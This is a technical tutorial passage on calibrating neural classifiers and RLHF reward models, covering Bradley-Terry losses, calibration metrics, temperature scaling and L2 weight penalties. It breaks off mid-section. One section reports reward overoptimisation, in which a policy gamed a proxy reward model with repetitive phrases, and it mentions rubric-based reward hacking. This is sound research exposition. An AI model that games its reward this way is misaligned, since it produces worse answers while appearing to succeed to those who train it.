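# Regularisation for calibrated uncertainty in neural networks and reward models

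## What calibration means and what a reward model does

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks that classify images or text also attach a probability to each prediction, and large modern networks tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply. Regularisation techniques, which restrain how a network fits its training data, affect both these probabilities and the network's accuracy on new data. Calibration matters especially for reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during its training. That training pushes the language model towards answers that score well, so a confident error in the reward model can lead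 the language model to learn the wrong behaviour.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces raw numbers, the logits. With two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88% and a logit of −2 gives 12%. With more than two classes, the network outputs one logit per class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence in the prediction.

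Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be right. This is a property of groups of predictions (a single prediction is just right or wrong), and practitioners usually compress the gap into one number, the expected calibration error. To show how things had changed, Guo and colleagues put a 5-layer network of a 1998 design beside a 110-layer one from 2016, both trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The older design's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

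### Why training keeps raising confidence

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. Its average over the whole population of cases is lowest exactly when the probabilities the network assigns equal the true ones. The loss therefore favours calibration, so overconfidence needs another explanation.

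Overconfidence arises because the training set is finite. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, and one example has a logit of 2 in the direction of the true label. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.127, and the network's confidence is 88%. Doubling the last layer's weights, and with them every logit, changes no prediction, but it cuts the loss on this example to 0.018 and raises confidence to 98%. Doubling them again cuts the loss to 0.0003 and raises confidence to 99.97%. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label, and it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits for as long as it runs. This also inflates the network's confidence in the predictions it gets wrong on new data.

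Guo and colleagues saw this in the training curves of a 110-layer network. After a cut in the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), both the error and the NLL on test images dropped at once. The NLL then got worse while the error kept improving, from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at picking the class, but its probabilities were becoming less reliable. Stopping early to fix calibration would therefore have made this network less accurate. When all logits are inflated alike, temperature scaling can correct the inflation by dividing them by one number fitted on held-out data after training.

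### Two kinds of uncertainty

Preference data come from raters who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Low confidence can have two different causes, and preference data contain both.

Suppose a prompt asks for a birthday toast, one answer is funny and the other sincere, and 60 out of 100 raters choose the funny one. More raters would make the 60% estimate more precise, but would not move it towards 100%. The raters' disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the labels themselves. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. If the raters have only compared fluent prose, and a language model then produces an answer that repeats one phrase over and over, the data don't determine what score it should get. A few dozen comparisons that include such answers would be enough to determine it.

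A calibrated network would give about 60% for the toasts. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the training data seldom show the split. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward-model data typically contain only one comparison per answer. The toasts enter the training set with the single label "funny one preferred", and a network large enough to memorise the pair will push its probability towards 100%. The repeated phrase poses a different problem. The network computes a logit for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the training loss does little to constrain the logit for those inputs.

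Regularisation is relevant to both problems. A large network has far more weights than its data can determine, so many weight settings fit the training labels about equally well but disagree elsewhere. Regularisation amounts to a preference among these settings. One family of methods adds a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Doubling the logits then increases the penalty, and confidence stops rising when the improvement in NLL no longer outweighs that increase. The other family, which includes Bayesian methods and ensembles, averages predictions over many weight settings instead of choosing one. If three settings that all fit the data give a new case probabilities of 99%, 95% and 10%, the average is 68%, and the disagreement is a warning that the data do not decide the case.

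### What a reward model learns

Pretraining on web text teaches a language model to continue text, but the loss doesn't measure whether the continuation is helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to train for helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022. Developers first train the model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this), and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

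The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small linear layer on top. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, takes the internal representation at the last token and turns it into a single number, the reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody supplies target values for this number. The data hold only choices between pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 best known for ranking players and teams, links choices to scores:

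$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

This is the NLL of a two-class classifier whose logit is the reward margin, the difference between the two rewards, so what holds for classifiers also holds here. A margin of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, training can still lower the loss by widening the margins. Lambert reports that practitioners most commonly train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, which is a crude form of regularisation.

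Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher sum. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula (a Gaussian gives the closely related Thurstone model). Under these assumptions, all the randomness in the labels comes from disagreement between raters. A 60/40 split corresponds to a margin of $\log 1.5$, about 0.41, which could reflect either a slight difference in quality that most raters miss or a matter of taste.

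The same paper shows how sparse a reward model's data are compared with the data in the formula's usual applications. A public arena that ranks chatbots compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A reward model typically has $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers. It cannot estimate an answer's value from that answer's own record, so it has to generalise from features of the text, which introduces epistemic uncertainty.

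Only differences between rewards affect the formula. Add a constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, and the margin becomes

$$\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r_\theta(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2),$$

so every preference probability stays where it was. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, as long as the training pairs compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 3 on its own thus means nothing, and comparing the reward of an answer to one question with that of an answer to another is hazardous. It also complicates any attempt to attach an error bar to a single reward, because part of what the error bar would cover is this arbitrary constant.

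### Optimising against the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model without changing the language model's weights is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original distribution. The usual formula for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. Later work has shown that this formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence.

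Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The language model in training, now called the policy $\pi$, generates answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable. The standard objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that training started from. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own answers. If the policy makes an answer 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm is 6.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that answer is 0.69 units of reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

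Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If overconfidence doubles every margin, best-of-n still picks the same answer, but reinforcement learning with KL strength $\beta$ behaves as it would have with the original rewards and a strength of $\beta/2$. Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model need only rank answers correctly therefore holds for best-of-n but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the margins determines how far the policy moves.

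### Reward overoptimisation

Both procedures search for answers with very high rewards. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality, and a harder search is more likely to find an overestimated answer. This leads to reward overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Human judgement is too expensive to consult at every step, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in its place. They trained a much smaller network, the proxy, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then trained the policy against the proxy. The proxy's score kept rising during the run, while the gold score began to collapse after a few thousand steps. When asked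 for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy eventually produced a long answer repeating "ensure compliance", "ensure integrity" and "quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

The two numbers come from different models, each with its own arbitrary zero, so the eight-point gap between them is not meaningful. The real evidence is that the two curves move in opposite directions. The proxy's score can still be read as a preference, since a reward of 7.1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.9% that a rater would choose the repeated phrases over an answer the proxy scores at 0. This is clear overconfidence about a kind of text that raters have no occasion to compare. Yang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in such regions, where training data is scarce. If the proxy had carried a usable measure of its epistemic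 uncertainty, the training could have discounted the score, and most work on uncertain reward models aims for this. Whether better uncertainty estimates would help enough has to be tested, since the proxy can also misjudge a smooth-looking answer near the training data.

### A different overconfidence: the language model's own answers

Language models can also be overconfident about whether their own answers are correct. This is a different problem from overconfidence in a reward model, though the literature uses the same word for both. A reward model's probability refers to which of two answers a rater will choose, whereas a language model's confidence refers to whether its own answer is true. That confidence can be wrong even when no reward model was used in training.

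Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts the calibration gap only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also offer a proof that such training must end with all probability on a single correct answer. This conclusion is too strong, because any spread of probability over correct answers earns the full reward, so the objective allows the collapse but doesn't require it. The measurements don't depend on the proof, and they show that replacing a reward model with a perfect checker removes one kind of overconfidence but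 can worsen the other.

### Where learned rewards remain in use

Checkable rewards have replaced reward models in much of reinforcement learning for language models. A checkable reward (called "verifiable" in the literature) comes from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs tests on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends checkable rewards wherever a task allows them, because the program takes almost no compute, returns the same score every time and is hard to game as long as it checks what the developer wants. In Lambert's account, the training of DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularised the approach, included a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable rewards and used preference reward models only in a final mixed stage.

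In late 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard part of training. Its runs, on tasks including software engineering, tool use and document tasks, use no KL penalty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards as post-training for the smaller of NVIDIA's two new models.

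No such program exists for open-ended helpfulness, so developers still learn the reward from preferences, though the form of the reward model has changed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a generative reward model for everything else. This generative reward model is a language model that judges an answer against a fixed reference answer. The developers train it on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above, so the statistical questions about margins and confidence still apply. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also includes an RLHF stage, after an earlier stage with checkable rewards, in which a generative reward model compares all pairs of sampled answers to a prompt. Most experiments on regularisation and uncertainty use the older design with a single scalar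 output, and how far their results transfer to generative judges is still an open question.

Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria written for each prompt, which a language model uses to grade the answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that they remain proxies. Even with a stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

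## How to measure whether a model is overconfident

The training loss does not reveal overconfidence, so a developer needs two separate sets of labelled examples that were not used in training. One is for choosing settings and fitting any correction to the model's confidence, and the other is for the final measurement. For a reward model, it is safest to split the data by prompt, so that all answers to the same prompt stay in the same set. The developer then groups the test predictions by confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each group, and computes two scores that need no grouping. Finally, the developer repeats these measurements on data unlike the training set.

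### Comparing confidence with accuracy

For each preference pair, a reward model predicts that the answer with the higher reward is the preferred one. Its confidence is the sigmoid of the reward margin, so it is never below 0.5. For example, a model tested on 1,000 held-out pairs might have a confidence of 0.95 on 400 pairs and be right on 80% of them, and a confidence of 0.65 on the other 600 and be right on 62%. A real model's confidences are spread over the whole range, so the developer sorts them into bins, commonly 15 intervals of equal width.

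A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Both points in the example, (0.95, 0.80) and (0.65, 0.62), lie below it, which indicates overconfidence when confidence is measured for the model's favoured answer. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, addresses this by colouring bins with more predictions more strongly.

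The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. In the example, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.078.

ECE uses the absolute value of the error, so an ECE of 0.078 could equally describe an underconfident model. The signed difference between average confidence and accuracy gives the direction. In the example it is 0.770 − 0.692 = +0.078, which is positive, so the model is overconfident. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) shows that ECE equals this difference whenever every bin is overconfident, which is why the two numbers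 agree here.

ECE also averages over bins that may differ in importance. Optimisation against a reward model favours large margins, so the gap of 0.15 at high confidence is more worrying than the overall ECE. The evidence for this gap is also stronger than for the gap of 0.03 at 0.65. The high-confidence bin has 400 pairs, so the standard error of its observed accuracy is about 2 percentage points, far smaller than the 15-point gap. The bin at 0.65 has 600 pairs and a standard error of about 2 points, so its 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

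### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

The NLL and the Brier score both work on single predictions and need no bins. Let $p_i$ be the confidence in the favoured answer on pair $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the rater preferred that answer and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i\log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

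Like the NLL, the Brier score is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones, which makes both of them proper scoring rules. The example model has an NLL of 0.656 and a Brier score of 0.215. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.693 and 0.25. (With several classes, the usual Brier score sums the squared errors over all classes. Applied to two classes, that version gives twice the value used here.)

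NLL penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction has an NLL of 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 9.2 at 0.9999, while its Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to just under 1. The model is wrong on 80 of the pairs where its confidence is 0.95, and these 80 pairs make up 8% of the data but 37% of the total NLL. NLL is therefore more sensitive to extreme margins, but a few mislabelled pairs can dominate it.

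Neither score means much on its own, because part of it comes from disagreement among raters. If every pair in a test set were like the birthday toasts, with raters split 60 to 40, a model that predicted that split exactly would still have an NLL of 0.673. The scores are useful for comparing two models on the same pairs.

### Why refinement needs its own number

A second model could rank every pair as the example model does but give every favoured answer a confidence of 0.692. This equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence is useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones, because it is the same for both. With the original model, a developer can use confidence to pick out 400 pairs on which the model is right 80% of the time.

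Singh and colleagues measure refinement by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The original model has an AUROC of 0.60, and the constant one has 0.50.

This number is still needed alongside the proper scores, because the constant model beats the original on both, with an NLL of 0.617 and a Brier score of 0.213. The original has the worse Brier score because its calibration gaps add 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.03² = 0.0095, while its ability to tell easier pairs from harder ones subtracts only 0.0078. A single score can hide which part improved, and this matters in practice because Singh and colleagues found that many regularisers lower ECE but also lower AUROC.

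### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If a bin contains equal numbers of predictions at 0.75 that are right 85% of the time and predictions at 0.85 that are right 75% of the time, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the bin looks calibrated. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that the customary 15 bins underestimate miscalibration in this way for some combinations of network and dataset.

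Narrow bins have the opposite fault of overstating the error. Each contains few predictions, so its observed accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE averages absolute gaps. Suppose 1,000 pairs fall evenly into 15 bins, about 67 to a bin, and the true accuracy in a bin is 70%. The observed accuracy will typically be off by about 0.045, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045. With 200 pairs the ECE would be about 0.10, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.014.

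In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated labels for a perfectly calibrated image classifier and computed its expected calibration error (ECE) on a million samples of 200 test examples each. With 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically large, even though the true calibration error was zero. To test whether this error changes decisions, they used ECE to choose among three ways of correcting the confidence of each of ten networks. The choice matched the one based on a more careful reference estimate for only three networks.

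*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the cube root of the test set's size. The bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when each bin held the same number of predictions. Their estimator uses such bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It matched the reference choice for seven of the ten networks. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the histogram with a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the first model's probabilities. For the absolute gap used in ECE, this classifier only has to find the direction of each error.

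A developer can also run a simpler check, similar to that simulation, on any test set by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the model's own probabilities and computing ECE against them. The average is the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. A measured ECE close to that average is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Counting preference pairs in both orders

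Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first. If a developer bins the model's probabilities that the first answer wins, the resulting ECE is meaningless, because the first answer wins every time. The example model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.95 on 320 pairs, 0.05 on 80, 0.65 on 372 and 0.35 on 228. The observed win rate is 100% in every bin, so the formula gives an ECE of 0.370. This procedure rewards overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated model with confidences of 0.80 and 0.62 would score worse, at 0.411.

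*RewardUQ* solves this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed. The 1,000 pairs become 2,000 entries. Of these, 400 have a predicted probability of 0.95, and 80% of them are winners. Another 400 have a predicted probability of 0.05, and 20% of them are winners. ECE is again 0.078, the same as for favoured answers alone. The diagram is now symmetric about its centre, and overconfidence appears as a curve that is too flat, below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. The doubled set still contains only 1,000 independent judgements, so any error bar should use that number. Swapping the two answers does not change NLL or Brier score.

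### Temperature scaling as the baseline

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training with a single number $T$. The developer freezes the network, computes its rewards on the held-out pairs reserved for fitting, and chooses the $T$ that minimises the NLL:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})}{T}\right)$$

Once the temperature $\hat T$ has been fitted, every margin is divided by it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) explains that a temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The temperature must be fitted on held-out pairs, because fitting it on perfectly ranked training pairs would only widen the margins further.

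A related method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant to the logit. The constant is unsuitable for a preference model because the probabilities for the two orders of a pair of responses would no longer sum to 1.

If the pairs used for fitting have the same accuracies as the 1,000 in the example, the best temperature is almost exactly 2. It halves the logits of 2.94 and 0.62, which lowers the corresponding confidences from 0.95 to 0.81 and from 0.65 to 0.58.

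| Confidence in the favoured answer | ECE | NLL | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (as trained) | 0.078 | 0.656 | 0.215 | 0.60 |
| 0.692 on every pair | 0 | 0.617 | 0.213 | 0.50 |
| 0.81 and 0.58 (temperature 2) | 0.031 | 0.601 | 0.207 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 and 0.62 (true accuracies) | 0 | 0.599 | 0.205 | 0.60 |

The remaining ECE comes mostly from the 600 less confident pairs, where the model is now slightly underconfident. Dividing every margin by the same constant cannot shrink the large margins by the right amount without also shrinking the small ones. Accuracy and AUROC are unchanged because the division preserves the order of the margins.

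Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit and can greatly reduce calibration error on real networks. Guo and colleagues report that it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing the 27.8% error rate. Giving each class its own scale did not generally improve the results, and fitting a full matrix of corrections to the same network overfitted badly, raising ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling made no useful difference on a news dataset where ECE was already below 1%.

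A regularised network will often have a lower ECE than an unregularised one, but so will the unregularised network with a fitted temperature, which takes very little computation. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting a separate temperature to each network first. In the example, knowing the true accuracy of both groups would improve the NLL only from 0.601 to 0.599, and a regulariser that only shrank the margins could gain no more than that. To be worth using, it would have to raise accuracy, separate right from wrong predictions better, or keep the probabilities reliable on new kinds of data.

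Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and combined several training-time remedies with ten corrections applied after training. One of the remedies was label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. They concluded that the training-time remedies were unnecessary if a correction was applied afterwards. They did not include weight penalties or Bayesian networks, so this conclusion may not hold for those methods.

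Temperature scaling is even less useful for training a policy, because it has the same effect as changing the KL strength $\beta$ and does not affect best-of-n sampling.

### Testing on data unlike the training set

A temperature is fitted to the average relation between margin and accuracy in one dataset, so the correction is wrong if that relation changes. Suppose the example model ranks only 55% of pairs correctly at a margin of 2.94 when the answers contain code. Matching that accuracy would take a temperature of nearly 15, but the fitted value of 2 leaves the confidence at 81%. The correction falls even further short for the repetitive answer that Yang and colleagues' proxy overrated. Dividing its reward of 7.1 by 2 only lowers the predicted chance that a rater prefers it to an answer scored 0 from 99.9% to 97%.

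*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial image models on inputs obscured by cloud, using temperatures fitted on clean images. At severity level 3, the correction barely changed one model's ECE, which was 0.400 before it and 0.403 after. By level 4 the correction was making ECE worse, but it still improved NLL at level 5, so a developer who reported only one of these measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

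*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted after training improved the calibration of recent image models on familiar data and under mild corruption, but under severe shift could make it worse than with no correction. This can happen when a model is underconfident on familiar data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which makes every prediction more confident, including those on shifted data where accuracy has dropped.

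The evidence closest to reward models comes from language models used as judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked eight small judges to state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains from arithmetic to summarisation. They fitted a temperature in each domain and applied it in every other. Average ECE fell from 0.393 to 0.281, so most of the error remained, and the Brier score got worse in 13% of the transfers. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain lowered ECE to 0.254 and worsened the Brier score in 9% of cases. Neither temperature changed AUROC, which was 0.611.

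The absolute ECE values should be read with caution because each test set had only 24 items in four bins. With six items per bin, a perfectly calibrated judge whose true accuracy was 50% would show an ECE of about 0.15. The Brier scores do not have this problem and give the same ranking, improving by an average of 0.147 with the borrowed temperature and 0.171 with the local one. The judges stated their confidence in words and rated single answers, so the effect may differ in size for reward margins.

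Unlabelled examples alone are not enough to correct a model's calibration in a new domain. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example of two domains that look identical and in which every answer receives the same score, but 25% of the answers are correct in one domain and 75% in the other. Without labels, any procedure must assign the same probability in both, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

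A developer can partly protect calibration against a shift without knowing the shift in advance. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few unrelated images to the data used for the correction made single networks better calibrated under shift, though often worse calibrated on familiar data. For a reward model, the unfamiliar data that matter are new prompts, other raters, and above all answers from the policy it will score. *RewardUQ* covers part of this by choosing settings on held-out pairs from the training source, UltraFeedback, and reporting results on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. Neither set contains answers from a policy trained against the reward model being tested, so a developer has to collect labels for some of those answers during the policy's training.

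## Setting a weight penalty

A weight penalty acts during training, so it can change how much the network relies on each feature of an answer, whereas temperature scaling only divides every margin by the same number after training. The most common form, the L2 penalty, adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The developer has to choose this constant, which in Bayesian terms expresses how large they expect the weights to be before looking at any data.

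### The L2 penalty as a prior

Bayes' rule relates the posterior over the weights $w$, given the data $D$, to the likelihood of the data and the prior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, and the prior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The density of this prior is proportional to $e^{-\lambda\|w\|^2/2}$, where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

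$$-\log p(w \mid D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the NLL on example $i$. The sum is the ordinary training loss, and the term after it is the L2 penalty. The weights that minimise the right-hand side are the most probable ones under the posterior, so minimising the penalised loss finds the MAP estimate. (A deep network has many local minima, and in practice training ends near one of them.) Training without a penalty corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, an infinitely wide prior.

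Training code nearly always minimises the mean loss instead of the sum, and this changes what the constant means. With a penalty of strength $c$, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w) + \frac{c}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Multiplying the objective by $n$ doesn't move its minimum, but it turns the penalty into $(nc/2)\|w\|^2$, so the prior precision is $\lambda = nc$. With $c = 0.01$ and 60,000 preference pairs, the precision is 600 and the prior standard deviation is about 0.04. Although this value of $c$ looks mild, it corresponds to a prior in which about 95% of the weights lie within 0.08 of zero. A prior standard deviation of 1 would need $c = 1/60{,}000$, or about 0.000017. Some code omits the factor of one half from the penalty, which doubles the precision for the same $c$.

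How tight 0.04 is depends on the layer. Common initialisation schemes give the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs a standard deviation of around 0.016, so this prior would barely constrain them. It would be very tight for a single weight on a feature with values around 1.

If $c$ stays fixed, the prior also gets tighter as the dataset grows. A developer who tunes $c$ on 6,000 pairs and then trains on 60,000 has to divide $c$ by 10 to keep the same prior.

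### Ten pairs and one feature

Consider a reward model with a single weight $w$. Its only input is a feature that equals 1 if the answer contains a worked example and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is $w$ times the feature. The training data are ten pairs, each with one answer of either type, and the raters chose the answer with the worked example every time. The reward margin is $w$ on every pair, so the penalised loss is

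$$10\log(1+e^{-w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so $\lambda w = 10(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(w)$ is the confidence. The left side is the penalty's pull towards zero, and the right side is the push from the ten pairs towards a larger weight.

With $\lambda = 0$ this equation has no finite solution, because $1-p$ is positive for every finite $w$. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weight, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of steps, so confidence tends to 1 and only the length of training limits it. Any positive $\lambda$ gives a finite solution. The table also includes a second feature that appears in only one pair, where the raters again preferred the answer that had it.

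| Prior precision λ | Prior standard deviation | Weight from ten pairs | Confidence | Weight from one pair | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | diverges | tends to 1 | diverges | tends to 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The ten pairs are not enough to determine which row is right. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every win rate as equally likely in advance, gives 11/12, or about 0.92, after ten wins out of ten, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.35 would match it. A developer has to use held-out pairs to choose $\lambda$.

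The conversion matters because, with a fixed penalty on the mean loss, adding more unanimous pairs doesn't raise the confidence. Suppose the developer in the example fixes $c = 0.1$ on the mean loss. For ten pairs, this is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$ and gives a confidence of 0.84. With 100 unanimous pairs, $\lambda$ becomes 10 and the confidence is still 0.84, as it would be with a million. If the developer fixes $\lambda$ at 1 instead, 100 pairs raise the confidence to 0.97.

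A weight penalty shrinks weights most where there is the least evidence, which a temperature can't do. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the model is almost as confident about the feature with one example as about the one with ten. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 shrinks the ten-example weight by a factor of 3.2 and the one-example weight by a factor of 8.4. A temperature of 3.2 would also lower confidence about the ten-example feature to 0.84, but it would leave confidence about the one-example feature at 0.74 instead of 0.60. Because the penalty shrinks the two weights by different factors, it changes how the model ranks answers when the two features conflict.

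The MAP estimate is still a single setting of the weights. Suppose the feature counts worked examples and, in a new pair, one answer has three more than the other. At $\lambda = 1$ the margin is 4.9 and the confidence is 0.993, although no training pair had a difference larger than one. Averaging over the posterior would account for uncertainty in the weight.

### Why weight decay is not always an L2 penalty

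Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. For plain gradient descent this is the same as an L2 penalty. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $c$, the slope of the penalty is $cw$, so a step on the penalised loss is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla L + c\,w) = (1-\eta c)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the mean loss.

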